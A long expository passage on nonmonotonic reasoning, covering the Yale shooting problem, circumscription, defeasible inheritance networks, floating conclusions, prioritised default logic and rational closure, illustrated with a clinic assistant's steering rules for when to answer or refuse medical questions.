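We reach the unintended model by reasoning backwards. If we first assume that nothing abnormal happens at the shooting, the person survives, so the gun can't have been loaded at that point. Since it was loaded at S1, the wait must have unloaded it. If we reason forwards instead, we first assume that nothing abnormal happens during the wait, and then have to accept an abnormality at the shooting. The conflict is between two applications of a single rule at different moments, whereas the Nixon diamond has two rules with visibly opposed conclusions. Hanks and McDermott were surprised to find several answers.

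Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers from default logic, using only normal defaults, and from a third logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle. Changing how they represented time made no difference. The result was a setback because researchers had long expected these logics to solve the frame problem. The axioms looked right, and few people had checked what followed from axioms like them. Hanks and McDermott described the earlier confidence, including their own, as "wishful thinking".

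### Replies to the shooting problem

The intended model puts its abnormality later than the unintended one. Yoav Shoham turned this into a principle called chronological minimisation, which prefers models where abnormalities happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott noted that the published versions of circumscription could not express this preference, because they compared sets without regard to time. They also gave a case where the principle misleads. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, we might reasonably assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

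Chronological minimisation does worse when we reason from a result back to its cause. Suppose you park your car on Monday evening, don't look at it on Tuesday, and find it gone on Wednesday morning. Chronological minimisation delays the abnormality as long as possible, so it puts the theft on Tuesday night, although nothing in the story makes Tuesday night more likely than Monday night.

Vladimir Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription minimises abnormality one point at a time, in an order the user specifies, such as from earlier to later. It handles a simple version of the story. But Hanks and McDermott objected that the order then determines the conclusions, and that we choose the order because we already know which conclusions we want. They argued that the circumscription formula therefore no longer justifies anything.

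Shoham's own solution was a logic of causal theories, which minimises what is known about each moment instead of what is true at it. For a restricted class of theories, it yields a single chronologically minimal model. Tın and Akman later used such theories to solve the shooting problem in a programming environment, in *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*. Hanks and McDermott accepted that the logic handles causation over time, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between minimal models in other subjects.

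Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. By axiom 3, a shot at S1, right after the gun is loaded, would be abnormal in both models, whether or not anyone fires it. In the intended model, S2 has the same facts as S1, so the shot at S2 adds no new kind of abnormality. The unintended model does add one, because waiting unloads the gun, so it is no longer minimal. The gun left for years is still a difficulty unless the description of a situation includes how long the gun has been lying there.

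### Which objects are exempt from which rules

Bastiaanse and Veltman require that if all we know about something is that it has property S, we can conclude that it has every property that S's normally have. Plain circumscription fails even this modest requirement. Take Reiter and Criscuolo's rules that adults are normally employed and students normally are not, and add that students are normally adults. If we know only that Carla is a student, one minimal model makes her an exception to the rule that students aren't employed, so we can't conclude that she is unemployed.

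Their remedy is the exemption principle. A student who obeyed both rules about students would be an adult without a job, and so could not also obey the rule that adults are employed. Students are therefore exempt from that rule. In general, let Σ be the set of rules, Σ_S the rules whose condition is S, and Δ any other set of rules. The principle is:

If Σ implies that every S is abnormal with respect to some rule in Δ ∪ Σ_S, then every S is abnormal with respect to some rule in Δ.

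We add the resulting exemptions to Σ, repeat until nothing new follows, and only then minimise abnormality. Carla is exempt from the rule about adults, so she is an unemployed adult in the remaining minimal models.

The principle requires only that students are normally adults, not that all of them are. This suits activation rules, whose conditions may be only roughly nested. For example, first-aid questions are exempt from R1 as long as they are normally medical.

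Prioritised circumscription and the exemption principle treat the burned dog differently. Under prioritised circumscription, refusing breaks only R2, so R1 applies again alongside R3. Under the exemption principle, the question is exempt from R1 because it is about first aid and from R2 because it is about a pet, so R3 alone produces the refusal. An earlier version of *Making the right exceptions* makes the same point by asking whether anyone would call a flying penguin a normal bird. For a steered model, this is a reason to keep R1's gate closed and let R3 add its own refusal vector.

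Bastiaanse and Veltman also give an algorithm that works on a network whose arrows are rules from one property to another. Suppose John is a master's student. Master's students are normally adults and normally not employed, while adults are normally employed and normally have a bank account.

1. From each property, find the smallest sets of arrows that lead to both a conclusion and its negation. From "master's student", the only such set contains the arrows to "adult" and "not employed", and the arrow from "adult" to "employed".
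2. Remove the arrows that start at the property itself, along with any rules that have no exceptions. This leaves the arrow from "adult" to "employed".
3. Pass the remaining sets back to everything from which a chain of positive arrows leads to the property, in this case to John.
4. Find every minimal way of deleting at least one arrow from each set. A conclusion follows if, after each such deletion, some path still leads to it.

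Only one minimal deletion is possible here, and it leads to the conclusion that John is an unemployed adult with a bank account. If arrows form a loop, step 2 treats the properties in the loop as one. Bastiaanse and Veltman proved that the algorithm and the circumscriptive definition agree on every argument that both can express, provided the rules are coherent. Two rules with the same condition and opposite conclusions are incoherent, because nothing that meets the condition can obey both. For example, if the clinic asked for both short and long answers to dosage questions, the exemption principle would imply that no dosage questions exist. An empty set after step 2 reveals such a problem, so an engineer could check for it before deploying the rules.

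Bastiaanse and Veltman object to letting users set priorities, because they think the meaning of "normally" determines which rule gives way. That is plausible for generalisations about students, but the clinic's rules are instructions, and the clinic is free to rank them. It must rank R4 and R5, because neither rule's condition normally implies the other's and the exemption principle leaves them in conflict.

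### Where minimisation expects exceptions

A minimal model has no exception that could be removed, but another model may still have fewer exceptions. Knoks gives the example of Alice, who has a sore throat, a runny nose, a cough and a blocked nose, but a normal temperature. Each of the four symptoms normally indicates a cold, while her temperature normally indicates that she doesn't have one. If Alice has a cold, one rule has an exception; if she doesn't, four do. Neither set of exceptions includes the other, so comparing them by inclusion doesn't settle whether she has a cold. Knoks proposes counting the exceptions instead and concluding that she does.

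Counting works for Alice because each symptom is a separate piece of evidence, but it handles exceptions to instructions poorly. In the burned-hand case, answering and refusing tie because each breaks one rule. If the clinic added a second general rule, "refuse questions about injuries", answering would break two rules and refusing only one. Counting would then favour refusing, although the clinic wrote R2 to permit exactly this answer. Steering methods that look for the smallest change to the activations minimise a different quantity, since a small change can break an important rule.

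Minimisation also assumes that exceptions don't come in clusters. In McCarthy's example, people normally live in the same city as their wife and their employer, but one man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Every minimal model puts him in one of those two cities. Yet McCarthy concedes that knowing one rule has failed makes it more likely that both have. A clinic could have the same problem if an unusually worded question caused errors in several of its gates at once.

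McCarthy's probabilistic reading of circumscription treats the chance that a bird can't fly as infinitesimal, and it can't weigh moderately strong pieces of evidence against each other. He also describes uses that involve no probabilities, such as the policy "the meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made". R1 is such a policy. Even if nine in ten medical questions asked for first aid, the clinic could still refuse all medical questions except those it has exempted. But "a question that mentions a dose is normally medical" is a guess about what people write, and a reasoner who assumes as few exceptions as possible will wrongly treat a question about a dose of plant fertiliser as medical unless it is flagged as an exception.

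## Defeasible inheritance: letting the more specific class win

In default logic and plain circumscription, the rules "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" don't settle whether a penguin flies until someone adds an exception or sets a priority. Inheritance networks already record that penguins are birds, and they use this fact to give priority to the more specific rule about penguins. In the 1980s researchers defined this idea precisely in several reasonable ways, but their definitions disagree even about very small networks.

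### Paths as arguments

An inheritance network consists of nodes, which stand for individuals or classes, and links between them. A positive link x → y means that x's are normally y's, and a negative link x ↛ y means that they normally are not. A path is a chain of links, read as an argument that the individual or class at the start belongs, or doesn't belong, to the class at the end. Only the last link of a path may be negative because, for example, if Clyde is not a whale, and whales are not grey, nothing follows about Clyde's colour.

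In the standard example, Clyde is an elephant:

- Clyde → royal elephant
- royal elephant → elephant
- elephant → grey
- royal elephant ↛ grey

The path from Clyde through "royal elephant" and "elephant" to "grey" has three links, while the path from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "not grey" has two. Early programs used the conclusion of the shorter path, a method that Brachman and Levesque (2005) call the shortest path heuristic. It gives the right answer here because nearby classes tend to be more specific.

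Adding the link Clyde → elephant, which is true and could already be inferred, creates a second path to "grey". This path has only two links, so it ties with the path to "not grey". If we also put a class such as "royal circus elephant" between Clyde and "royal elephant", the path to "not grey" grows to three links, and the heuristic classifies Clyde as grey.

Activation rules have many such redundant links. The gates of R1 and R2 both read the activations directly, so the burned-hand question is one link from "medical" and one link from "first aid". Path length therefore can't show which condition is narrower. The engineer has to supply that information separately, as the link first aid → medical.

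David Touretzky's 1986 book *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* replaced link counting with a measure called inferential distance. "Royal elephant" is nearer to Clyde than "elephant" by this measure, because a path runs from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant". The nearer class overrides, or preempts, the farther one. The redundant link doesn't change the result, since the path through "royal elephant" is still there. Nixon's conflict remains unresolved because neither "Quaker" nor "Republican" lies on a path from Nixon to the other.

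### The sceptical algorithm

Touretzky's system was credulous and could produce several extensions. Horty, Thomason and Touretzky (1987), in *A Skeptical Theory of Inheritance in Nonmonotonic Semantic Networks*, defined a single set of acceptable paths for any network without loops. Koons (2025), in *Semantic Inheritance Networks*, states the conditions. The network supports every single link. It supports a longer path from x through u to y, ending in a positive link, if

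1. it supports the part of the path from x to u;
2. it contains the link u → y;
3. it does not contain the direct link x ↛ y;
4. for every supported path from x to a node v with v ↛ y, there is a node z with z → y, where z is either x itself or lies on a supported path from x to v.

In the fourth condition, v is an opponent and z is a more specific class that overrides it. For paths that end in a negative link, → y and ↛ y are swapped. The algorithm processes pairs of nodes in order of the longest chain of links between them, so each check uses only paths it has already evaluated.

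For Clyde, with the redundant link included, it runs as follows:

| Path | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each single link | Yes | By definition |
| Clyde → royal elephant → elephant | Yes | Nothing opposes it |
| royal elephant → elephant → grey | No | The network contains royal elephant ↛ grey |
| Clyde → elephant → grey | No | "Royal elephant" opposes it, and no class nearer to Clyde has a positive link to "grey" |
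| Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey | No | Same reason |
| Clyde → royal elephant ↛ grey | Yes | "Elephant" opposes it, but "royal elephant" lies on a supported path from Clyde to "elephant" |

The algorithm concludes that Clyde is not grey.

When an exception has its own exception, the algorithm can accept a wrong argument. For the burned dog, the links are pet first aid → first aid → medical → refuse, with first aid ↛ refuse for R2 and pet first aid → refuse for R3. The algorithm correctly supports R3's path to "refuse". But it also reinstates R1's path through "medical", because "pet first aid" overrides that path's only opponent, "first aid". Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, describe a case of this kind as a right conclusion reached by a wrong argument, and propose rejecting any path that a valid path overrides.

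Relying on the wrong argument can give an unwarranted result when the rules have slightly different conclusions. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, discusses John Horty's example, in which Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. If the exception for department X revives the general rule, we conclude that its new employees are millionaires, although the exception only supports their having at least half a million.

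But Prakken also gives a case where the general rule should return. Suppose that theft may carry up to six years in prison, that theft out of poverty may not carry more than three, and that theft during a riot must carry more than four, with each rule outranking the one before. A poor person who steals during a riot should then get between four and six years, so the six-year limit still applies. Prakken explains that a stronger reason for a sentence outweighs a weaker one without cancelling it. The clinic's engineer must likewise decide whether R3 revives R1's push or replaces it, and the network's links don't determine which.

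### Overriding a class reached by another route

*A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) collects cases where sound definitions of inheritance disagree. Suppose Clyde is also an African elephant, and the path Clyde → African elephant → elephant replaces his direct link to "elephant". Touretzky's original definition uses on-path preemption, which lets "royal elephant" override a path only if that path is a shortcut past it. The path through "African elephant" is a different route, not a shortcut, so this definition leaves Clyde's colour undecided.

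The computer scientist Erik Sandewall objected that Clyde is plainly not grey, since African elephants are grey only because elephants are. He proposed off-path preemption, where "royal elephant" overrides "elephant" whichever path leads to "elephant". The sceptical algorithm does this too, because its fourth condition requires some path through z to v, which need not be the path the opposing argument follows.

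Touretzky and his co-authors answered with the example of a marine chaplain called George. Marines and chaplains are normally men, men normally drink beer, and chaplains normally don't. Off-path preemption implies that George doesn't drink beer, while on-path preemption leaves it undecided. The cautious answer seems better here, because George might be like other marines, and we don't know how many of them drink beer.

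The two networks have the same shape, so if the intuitions about Clyde and George are both right, no definition that looks only at the links can match both. The intuitions differ because of what we know about marines. If marines drink unusually heavily, Touretzky and colleagues suggest recording this with a direct link from "marine" to "beer drinker". The link adds no new information about marines in general, but it counts as separate evidence about George.

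The clinic can use the same device. Suppose questions about accidents at work are normally medical, and someone asks for first aid after a burn at work. Under off-path preemption, R2 applies and the question is answered. This is right if the clinic refuses questions about work accidents only because they are medical. If it has another reason, such as legal liability, the engineer should add the link work accident → refuse, which leaves the rules in conflict until the clinic decides the case.

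Researchers also disagree about whether classes pass properties down or arguments build up from the individual. Suppose the members of a club are normally Quakers and normally Republicans, so that their pacifism is undecided, while the club's youth branch is normally not Republican. On the downward view, the club has no conclusion about pacifism to pass on, so we conclude nothing about the youth branch. On the upward view, the argument through "Republican" fails at its first step, so we conclude that the branch is pacifist. Schlechta and Makinson prefer the upward view because the downward one can ignore more specific information, as it does here.

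### Whether an undecided conflict spreads

We can add three links to Nixon's network: pacifists are normally anti-military, Republicans are normally football fans, and football fans are normally not anti-military. The sceptical algorithm drops both arguments about whether Nixon is a pacifist because they conflict. This leaves the argument through "football fan" unopposed, so the algorithm concludes that Nixon is not anti-military. This behaviour is called ambiguity blocking because the ambiguity about whether he is a pacifist does not carry over to whether he is anti-military.

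Under ambiguity propagation, the doubt about whether Nixon is a pacifist extends to whether he is anti-military. If he is a pacifist, he might be anti-military, so we should draw no conclusion about either. A credulous reasoner would reach different answers in different extensions, which is one reason for a sceptic to abstain.

In a sharper case from Prakken, Dixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a resident of Chicago. Residents of Chicago normally own a gun, pacifists normally don't, and the rule about pacifists is the stronger one. With blocking, we conclude that Dixon owns a gun, because his being a Republican blocks the conclusion that he is a pacifist, and we then can't use that conclusion against his owning a gun. Prakken finds this self-defeating, since blocking is meant to be especially cautious but draws a conclusion that a milder scepticism withholds. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta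 called arguments like the one for Dixon's pacifism "zombies" because we can't accept them, but they can still undermine other arguments.

Blocking could cause a mistake in the clinic. Suppose a nurse checks long answers before they go out, while messages to children normally go out at once. When the ten-year-old asks about a dose, R4 and R5 conflict over length. If the system closes both gates, nothing triggers the check, and the message goes out. A propagating system would leave the check undecided, and the clinic could have a nurse review every undecided message. The system would have to record the conflict, because two closed gates look the same as two rules that never fired.

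The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's grounded semantics is one method that keeps such a record. We first accept every argument that has no attacker, then every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeat until nothing changes. In Dixon's case every argument has an attacker, so we accept none, and the question about the gun stays undecided.

Matching exactly what all credulous extensions have in common is much harder. Schlechta and Makinson report that finding this common part is NP-hard. They also report Schlechta's proof that, under one weak technical condition, no direct sceptical definition with a fixed, finite number of truth values can always reproduce it. Adding a third value, "invalid but still destructive", solves Nixon's problem but gives wrong answers in other networks.

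### Floating conclusions

The clinic's phone number, which both short and long answers would include, is a floating conclusion, meaning that every extension contains it but for different reasons. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg. Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically extreme. A sceptic who accepts only the arguments that all extensions share learns nothing new about Nixon, while one who accepts the conclusions they share infers that he is extreme. Ginsberg thought this inference was obviously correct, and raised it as an objection when Horty and his colleagues presented their algorithm in 1987.

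Horty replied with a story in *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002). A man's parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars. He wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits half a million. His brother, who is extremely reliable, writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. The letters can't both be right, but each implies that he will inherit half a million.

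Horty would not pay the deposit, and most people he asked were suspicious of the conclusion too. If the man had only the brother's letter, paying would be reasonable. The sister's letter supports the same conclusion but makes it less secure, because it gives a reason to distrust the brother. At least one sibling is wrong, so both may be, and the man may inherit nothing. Inferring a floating conclusion assumes that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why a sceptic must assume that. The inference is harder to avoid in default logic and circumscription than in path-based systems, because the first two keep the conclusions and discard the arguments.

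Prakken agrees that we should reject the floating conclusion when witnesses contradict each other, but he attributes the problem to missing information. We know that such witnesses lose credibility, and once we add this as an undercutting rule, neither testimony counts and the floating conclusion no longer follows. Other floating conclusions seem sound. For example, a man born in the Netherlands with a Norwegian name is probably Dutch or Norwegian, and either way he probably likes ice skating.

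Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compared ten examples and judged the floating conclusion acceptable in four. They recommend accepting floating conclusions by default, but rejecting one if the conflict discredits the sources, as in the yacht story, or if a compromise between the two sides is plausible and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For example, if Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, it may be orange. We then shouldn't conclude that it has a primary colour, but we can still conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue.

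Compromise is the more likely problem with steering, because adding a "short" and a "long" vector may well produce an answer of medium length. The clinic's rules attach the phone number to short answers and to long ones, so no rule covers a medium one. If the clinic wants the number in every answer about a dose, the engineer should attach it to "dosage question", so that it doesn't depend on how the length conflict is resolved.

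### What small examples can establish

By the time Horty wrote about the yacht, researchers had spent some fifteen years inventing small networks and checking whether each theory gave the answer they expected. Sandewall (2010), in *Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization*, criticised this practice, including in his own early work. Nobody had systematically derived the networks from the situations they were meant to represent, so there was no independent standard for the right answer. Geneviève Simonet had found further cases where his 1986 rules gave wrong answers, and later found cases where her own correction did too.

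Sandewall's remedy was to give each link a checkable meaning. A link from c to d means that at least a proportion p of the c's are d's. Its doubt index is m = −Φ ln p, where Φ is a scaling constant, so multiplying proportions along a path is equivalent to adding doubts. With Φ = 1,000, a link that holds for 90% of cases has a doubt of about 105. A path of six such links has a doubt of 632 and still covers 53% of cases, but a seventh link brings the coverage below half. He therefore limits the total doubt, which makes path length matter again, this time as a measure of reliability.

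Multiplying is valid only if the c's are not concentrated among the exceptions. In Sandewall's example, most birds in a park are doves and most doves are grey, but half the birds in the park are white. A negative link from "birds in the park" to "grey" would be false, so he adds a separate device, a defeater, that blocks the inference to "grey" without supporting a different conclusion. This is Pollock's undercutting, which networks with only positive and negative links can't express directly.

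The new meaning also revealed an error that did not appear in the familiar examples. Citizens of Guyana live in Latin America, most people there have a spouse whose first language is Spanish or Portuguese, and most people with such a spouse speak one of those languages. But most Guyanese speak English. Path-based theories block only the last step, so they still imply that most Guyanese have a Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking spouse. Sandewall's method leaves both steps in doubt.

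It doesn't settle everything, though. If Nixon's node stands for a whole class of people, Sandewall thinks that class would most likely contain a mixture of pacifists and others, which favours blocking both arguments. But blocking both leads to the doubtful conclusion about the military, so his procedure minimises the number of defeaters instead. He acknowledges that some of its results are still unreasonable.

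An example can refute a theory when the answer is beyond dispute, as it is for Clyde and the shortest path. It can also show that two definitions differ or, as with George, that the network leaves out something we rely on. Successful examples, however many, don't show that a definition will handle the next network correctly. Even an apparent refutation may fail, because a reader can easily add a fact without noticing, and Prakken points out that new facts are supposed to overturn conclusions in defeasible reasoning. Schuster and her co-authors caution that they asked mostly academics and ran no formal study.

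Activation rules need to be checked both by measurement and by asking the staff. An engineer can measure how often first-aid questions are medical, and *An argument-based approach to reasoning with specificity* (Dung and Son, 2001) shows that R2 should count as more specific only where those questions are medical. Measurement can't settle what an instruction such as R1 should require, but the staff can decide what the assistant should do about a burn at work. If two of them disagree, the engineer can ask what each assumes about work accidents and write the missing rule before adjusting any gate.

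## Where priorities between rules come from

Specificity ranks the penguin rule above the bird rule, but it doesn't order Nixon's two rules or the clinic's R4 and R5. Priorities can come from three sources. An engineer can rank the rules by hand. A program can compare the rules' conditions and put the narrower rule first. Or an organisation can adopt a norm, such as "the higher authority prevails" or "the later rule prevails", and rank the rules by who wrote them and when.

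A handwritten ranking can order any two rules, but an engineer who ranks 40 rules has ordered 780 pairs, most of them without thinking about it. The question about quantum tunnelling went to the mathematics model because of such a ranking. Preferring the more specific rule requires no such judgement, but it works only where one rule's condition contains the other's, and *Evaluating Defaults* points out that conflicting rules don't always fit into neat hierarchies. Norms can settle many of the remaining cases if someone has recorded each rule's author and date, though two norms may conflict.

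### Reasoning with a ranking

In the early 1990s Gerhard Brewka, and separately Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder, added rankings to Reiter's logic to create prioritised default logic. In Brewka's version, we list the defaults from highest to lowest, apply the highest unused one whose prerequisite we have derived and whose conclusion nothing contradicts, and then start again from the top. For Tweety, we apply "penguins don't fly" first, which blocks "birds fly" and leaves only one extension. If the ranking leaves some pairs unordered, we repeat the procedure for every complete list that respects it, and the Nixon example still has two extensions. Baader and Hollunder worked on databases of concept definitions. *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Delgrande and Schaub, 1996) explains that their ranking comes from the definitions themselves, which state that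 one concept falls under another.

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, tests a whole set of defaults at once. Relative to a set S, a default is

- triggered if the facts and the conclusions of S imply its condition;
- conflicted if they imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- defeated if a triggered default of higher priority has an incompatible conclusion.

A set of defaults S is stable if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. For Tweety, the only stable set contains only the penguin rule. A stable set gives an extension unless its support is circular, as with the single rule "if A, then A".

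Brewka's procedure and Horty's definition can give different results. Suppose the first rule is "A holds by default", the second is "if A holds, then by default A does not hold", and the second has higher priority. Brewka's procedure applies the first rule, because nothing has triggered the second yet, and A then blocks the second. Under Horty's definition no set of rules is stable, because accepting A triggers the second rule, which defeats the first. Both defaults are normal, so without the priority an extension would be guaranteed to exist. An engineer who adds a ranking must therefore also choose how to reason with it.

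### Norms as rules about rules

Horty also allows defaults whose conclusion is that one default outranks another, so norms about priority can be written in the same language as the rules they govern. Suppose the clinic's medical director decides that R5 outranks R4, so that answers about doses are complete even when a child asks. A year later the web team decides that R4 outranks R5. The norm that the higher authority prevails supports the director's decision, while the norm that the later rule prevails supports the web team's.

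Horty's extended version of the Nixon diamond has this structure, with two rules that reach opposite conclusions, two more that rank the first pair in opposite ways, and a fifth that ranks those rankings. If the clinic's fifth rule puts the director's decisions above the web team's, the only stable set contains the director's decision, R5 and the fifth rule, and the child gets a long answer. Someone could challenge the fifth rule too, so at some level the clinic has to decide without appealing to another rule.

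### Where a fixed ranking fails

It would be convenient to compute a ranking from specificity once and use it for every input. In *On Specificity in Default Logic*, Rintanen examined whether such a ranking can reproduce defeasible inheritance. The method compares extensions lexicographically, so the better of two extensions is the one that applies the highest-ranked default on which they differ. If the ranking is incomplete, an extension is preferred when it beats all others under at least one complete ranking that respects the given order.

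Even a small network can need priorities between rules that don't contradict each other. Suppose we add "grey animals are normally hard to see" to the rules about royal elephants. To conclude that a royal elephant isn't grey, we must rank "royal elephants aren't grey" above both "elephants are grey" and "grey animals are hard to see". Without the second priority, some complete ranking puts the visibility rule on top, and the extension where the elephant is grey is preferred because it applies that rule.

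Rintanen gives a way to compute these priorities and proves that they reproduce one existing inheritance theory, for a single individual and for networks whose links between classes all allow exceptions. Outside such networks, the method can omit priorities that we need. If the last rule becomes "grey animals in fog are hard to see", the computation leaves out fog when it processes royal elephants, so it omits a priority that we need when there is fog. Rintanen thought a better definition of specificity could fix this.

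Facts with an "if" in them are a harder problem. Take the earlier rules about students, adults and employment, and add three of the same form: trainees are normally staff, staff are normally well paid, and trainees normally aren't. Now consider two people:

- Ann is a student, and if she is employed, she is a trainee. We want to conclude that she isn't employed. This requires "students aren't employed" to outrank "trainees aren't well paid", because the extension in which she has a job also applies the rule about trainees.
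- Bob is a trainee, and if he is well paid, he is a student. We want to conclude that he isn't well paid, which requires the opposite ranking.

No fixed ranking gives both answers. Rintanen concluded that lexicographic priorities are generally too weak for inheritance-like reasoning, but hoped they would be satisfactory for a wide class of theories if the facts were plain statements such as "Ann is a student".

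Dung and Son found a failure that can arise from plain facts alone. In their example, students are normally young adults, all young adults are adults, adults are normally married, and students are normally unmarried.

| Person | Facts | Fixed ranking | Inheritance theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student aged 20 | Student, young adult, adult | Not married | Not married |
| Student aged 50 | Student, adult, not a young adult | Not married | Undecided |

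To get the first answer, a fixed ranking has to put the rule about students above the rule about adults. The same ranking applies to the 50-year-old student. But the rule about students counts as more specific only because students are taken to be young adults, and this student isn't one. The priority is therefore unjustified in this case, and the ranking produces a conclusion that the rules don't support.

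Dung and Son therefore make priority conditional on other defaults. Default A is more specific than default B, relative to a set K of defaults, if their conclusions are incompatible, A's condition together with K and the background facts implies B's condition, and A's condition is consistent with K. Here K contains "students are normally young adults". The 50-year-old's age contradicts that default, so the priority no longer applies. Dung and Son translate such theories into Reiter's logic, and the size of the translation grows only polynomially.

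The clinic could make the same mistake if R2's gate tested only for first aid. First-aid questions are normally about fresh injuries, which makes them medical, and this is a reason to rank R2 above R1. But a student might ask which dose of adrenaline a first-aid exam expects. That question is medical even though it isn't about an injury, and with a fixed ranking the clinic would answer it although the reason for the ranking doesn't apply. A fixed ranking is safe if R2's gate includes R1's test for "medical".

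### Rules that yield without a conflict

So far a priority has mattered only when two conclusions clash. Horty's *Defaults with priorities* (2007) uses an example about ruffed finches to show that we may want to suspend a general rule in favour of a more specific one even when both conclusions could be true. For example, the clinic might link to its general advice page in replies to medical questions and to its emergency page in replies to first-aid questions. A reply can contain both links, but someone with a burned hand needs only the emergency link. The paper leaves such cases open.

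In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty extended the logic to undercutting, where a default may conclude that another default is "out" and so can't be triggered. The clinic could write "first aid → the general link rule is out". Someone has to write this rule because comparing the two conditions doesn't show that the general link is unwanted.

It is tempting to treat "out" as an extremely low priority. Horty once built a theory in which excluding a rule meant lowering its priority below a threshold. Such a theory also excludes every rule that already ranked lower, which is right in one of Horty's stories and wrong in another:

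- A mathematician announces a proof of a conjecture. A more reliable one announces a proof that it is false. A third, more reliable still, says that the second is too unreliable to trust. The first is even less reliable, so we should disregard both proofs.
- A captain orders a soldier to do something. A major orders the soldier not to. A colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order stands, although the captain has the lowest rank.

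Both stories have the same rules and rankings, so a ranking doesn't determine which rules still apply after one is switched off. The clinic would have to say whether ignoring the web team also means ignoring everyone ranked below it.

Pollock does not let a weaker rule switch off a stronger one. Horty does, but a rule's author can protect the rule by adding "and this rule is not out" to its conclusion. The clinic would probably want that protection for a safety rule such as R1.

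### Compiling specificity in advance

Delgrande and Schaub's method checks for specificity conflicts before answering any questions and rewrites the rules involved, so it needs no separate ranking and any program for Reiter's original logic can use the rewritten rules.

1. Sort the rules into layers. A set of rules tolerates a rule if some situation satisfies the rule's condition and conclusion without breaking anything in the set. The rules that the whole set tolerates form the bottom layer. Remove them and repeat with the rest.
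2. Find every smallest set of rules that has more than one layer. "Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" form such a set, and removing any one of them leaves a single layer.
3. Within each set, find the rules from different layers whose joint application would be contradictory. Add to the justification of the lower rule that the higher one does not apply.

For the penguin, this turns "birds fly" into "bird : flies ∧ ¬penguin / flies", which Reiter and Criscuolo had written by hand. "Birds have wings" belongs to no conflicting set, so it is unchanged and still implies that penguins have wings. The two rules about Nixon form a single layer, so the method leaves their conflict unresolved.

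The clinic would no longer have to edit R1 by hand to add its new rule for nurses, because the method would add "¬nurse" to R1's justification. The method wouldn't change R3, since a nurse's question and a question about a burned pet overlap without either containing the other. Adding a rule never invalidates a conflicting set that the program has already found, so the program only has to look for new ones. Delgrande and Schaub show that, in the worst case, the number of conflicting sets grows exponentially. If an argument passes through n stages with two alternatives at each, one exception at the end creates 2ⁿ of them.

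*Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (2013) compiles a ranking slightly differently. It turns "birds fly" into "if it is a bird, it flies and is not an ostrich", so applying the rule to an unfamiliar bird also implies that it isn't an ostrich. In the clinic, applying R1 to an unclear medical question would also imply that the question isn't about first aid. Delgrande and Schaub's version only assumes this, without concluding it.

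### Rational closure and the drowning problem

Sorting rules into layers can also define what follows from them, without any translation into defaults. Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor studied conditionals of the form "typically, if a then b", and their framework is known as KLM. Rational closure is its standard way of drawing conclusions. We first read all the conditionals as ordinary if-then sentences and call this set E₀. E₁ keeps only the sentences whose conditions are impossible given E₀, E₂ keeps those whose conditions are impossible given E₁, and so on. The rank of a statement is the number of the first set with which it is consistent. Rational closure accepts "typically, if a then b" exactly when

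rank(a) < rank(a ∧ ¬b)

so that a without b is more exceptional than a alone.

Given the rules "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", "bird" has rank 0 and "penguin" has rank 1. A flying penguin has rank 2, so we conclude that penguins don't fly, and nobody had to supply a priority. But even if we add the rule "birds have wings", rational closure doesn't let us conclude that penguins have wings. Because a penguin is exceptional in one respect, every rule about ordinary birds stops applying to it, which is called the drowning problem.

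The same thing would happen in the clinic if it added the rule "replies to medical questions include the phone number". R1 and this rule have rank 0, and R2 has rank 1. The burned-hand question then has four possible replies:

| Reply | Rank 1 rules broken | Rank 0 rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with number | None | R1 |
| Answer, without number | None | R1, phone number |
| Refuse, with number | R2 | None |
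| Refuse, without number | R2 | Phone number |

Rational closure compares replies only by the highest rank at which they break a rule. The first two replies tie, so rational closure supports answering but doesn't support including the number.

Lexicographic closure, which Lehmann proposed in 1995, counts the broken rules at each rank, starting from the highest. The first two replies break the same number of rules at rank 1, but at rank 0 the first breaks one and the second breaks two, so the reply should include the number. Counting by rank also prevents a second general rule, such as "refuse questions about injuries", from helping the first override R2, because R2 has a higher rank.

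System W, a more recent method by Christian Komo and Christoph Beierle, sorts the conditionals into layers by tolerance and compares sets of broken rules instead of counting them. At the highest layer where two situations' sets differ, one situation is better if its set is a proper subset of the other's. In the table, {R1} is a proper subset of {R1, phone number}, so System W also includes the number.

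The methods give different results for Alice, who has four cold symptoms and a normal temperature. All five rules have rank 0, so lexicographic closure counts the rules on each side and yields the same conclusion Knoks reached, that she has a cold. System W compares sets of rules instead, so it yields no conclusion. Rational closure yields none either.

### Exception closure

Madzime and Meyer, in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning* (2026), found a condition on the rules under which all three methods give the same result as letting the most specific rule win. They study rules that classify things by yes-or-no features. Each rule has a body, which lists features that must be present or absent, and a label, 0 or 1. One body extends another if it contains all its requirements and at least one more. Two bodies are compatible if something could satisfy both. A complete pattern specifies every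 feature.

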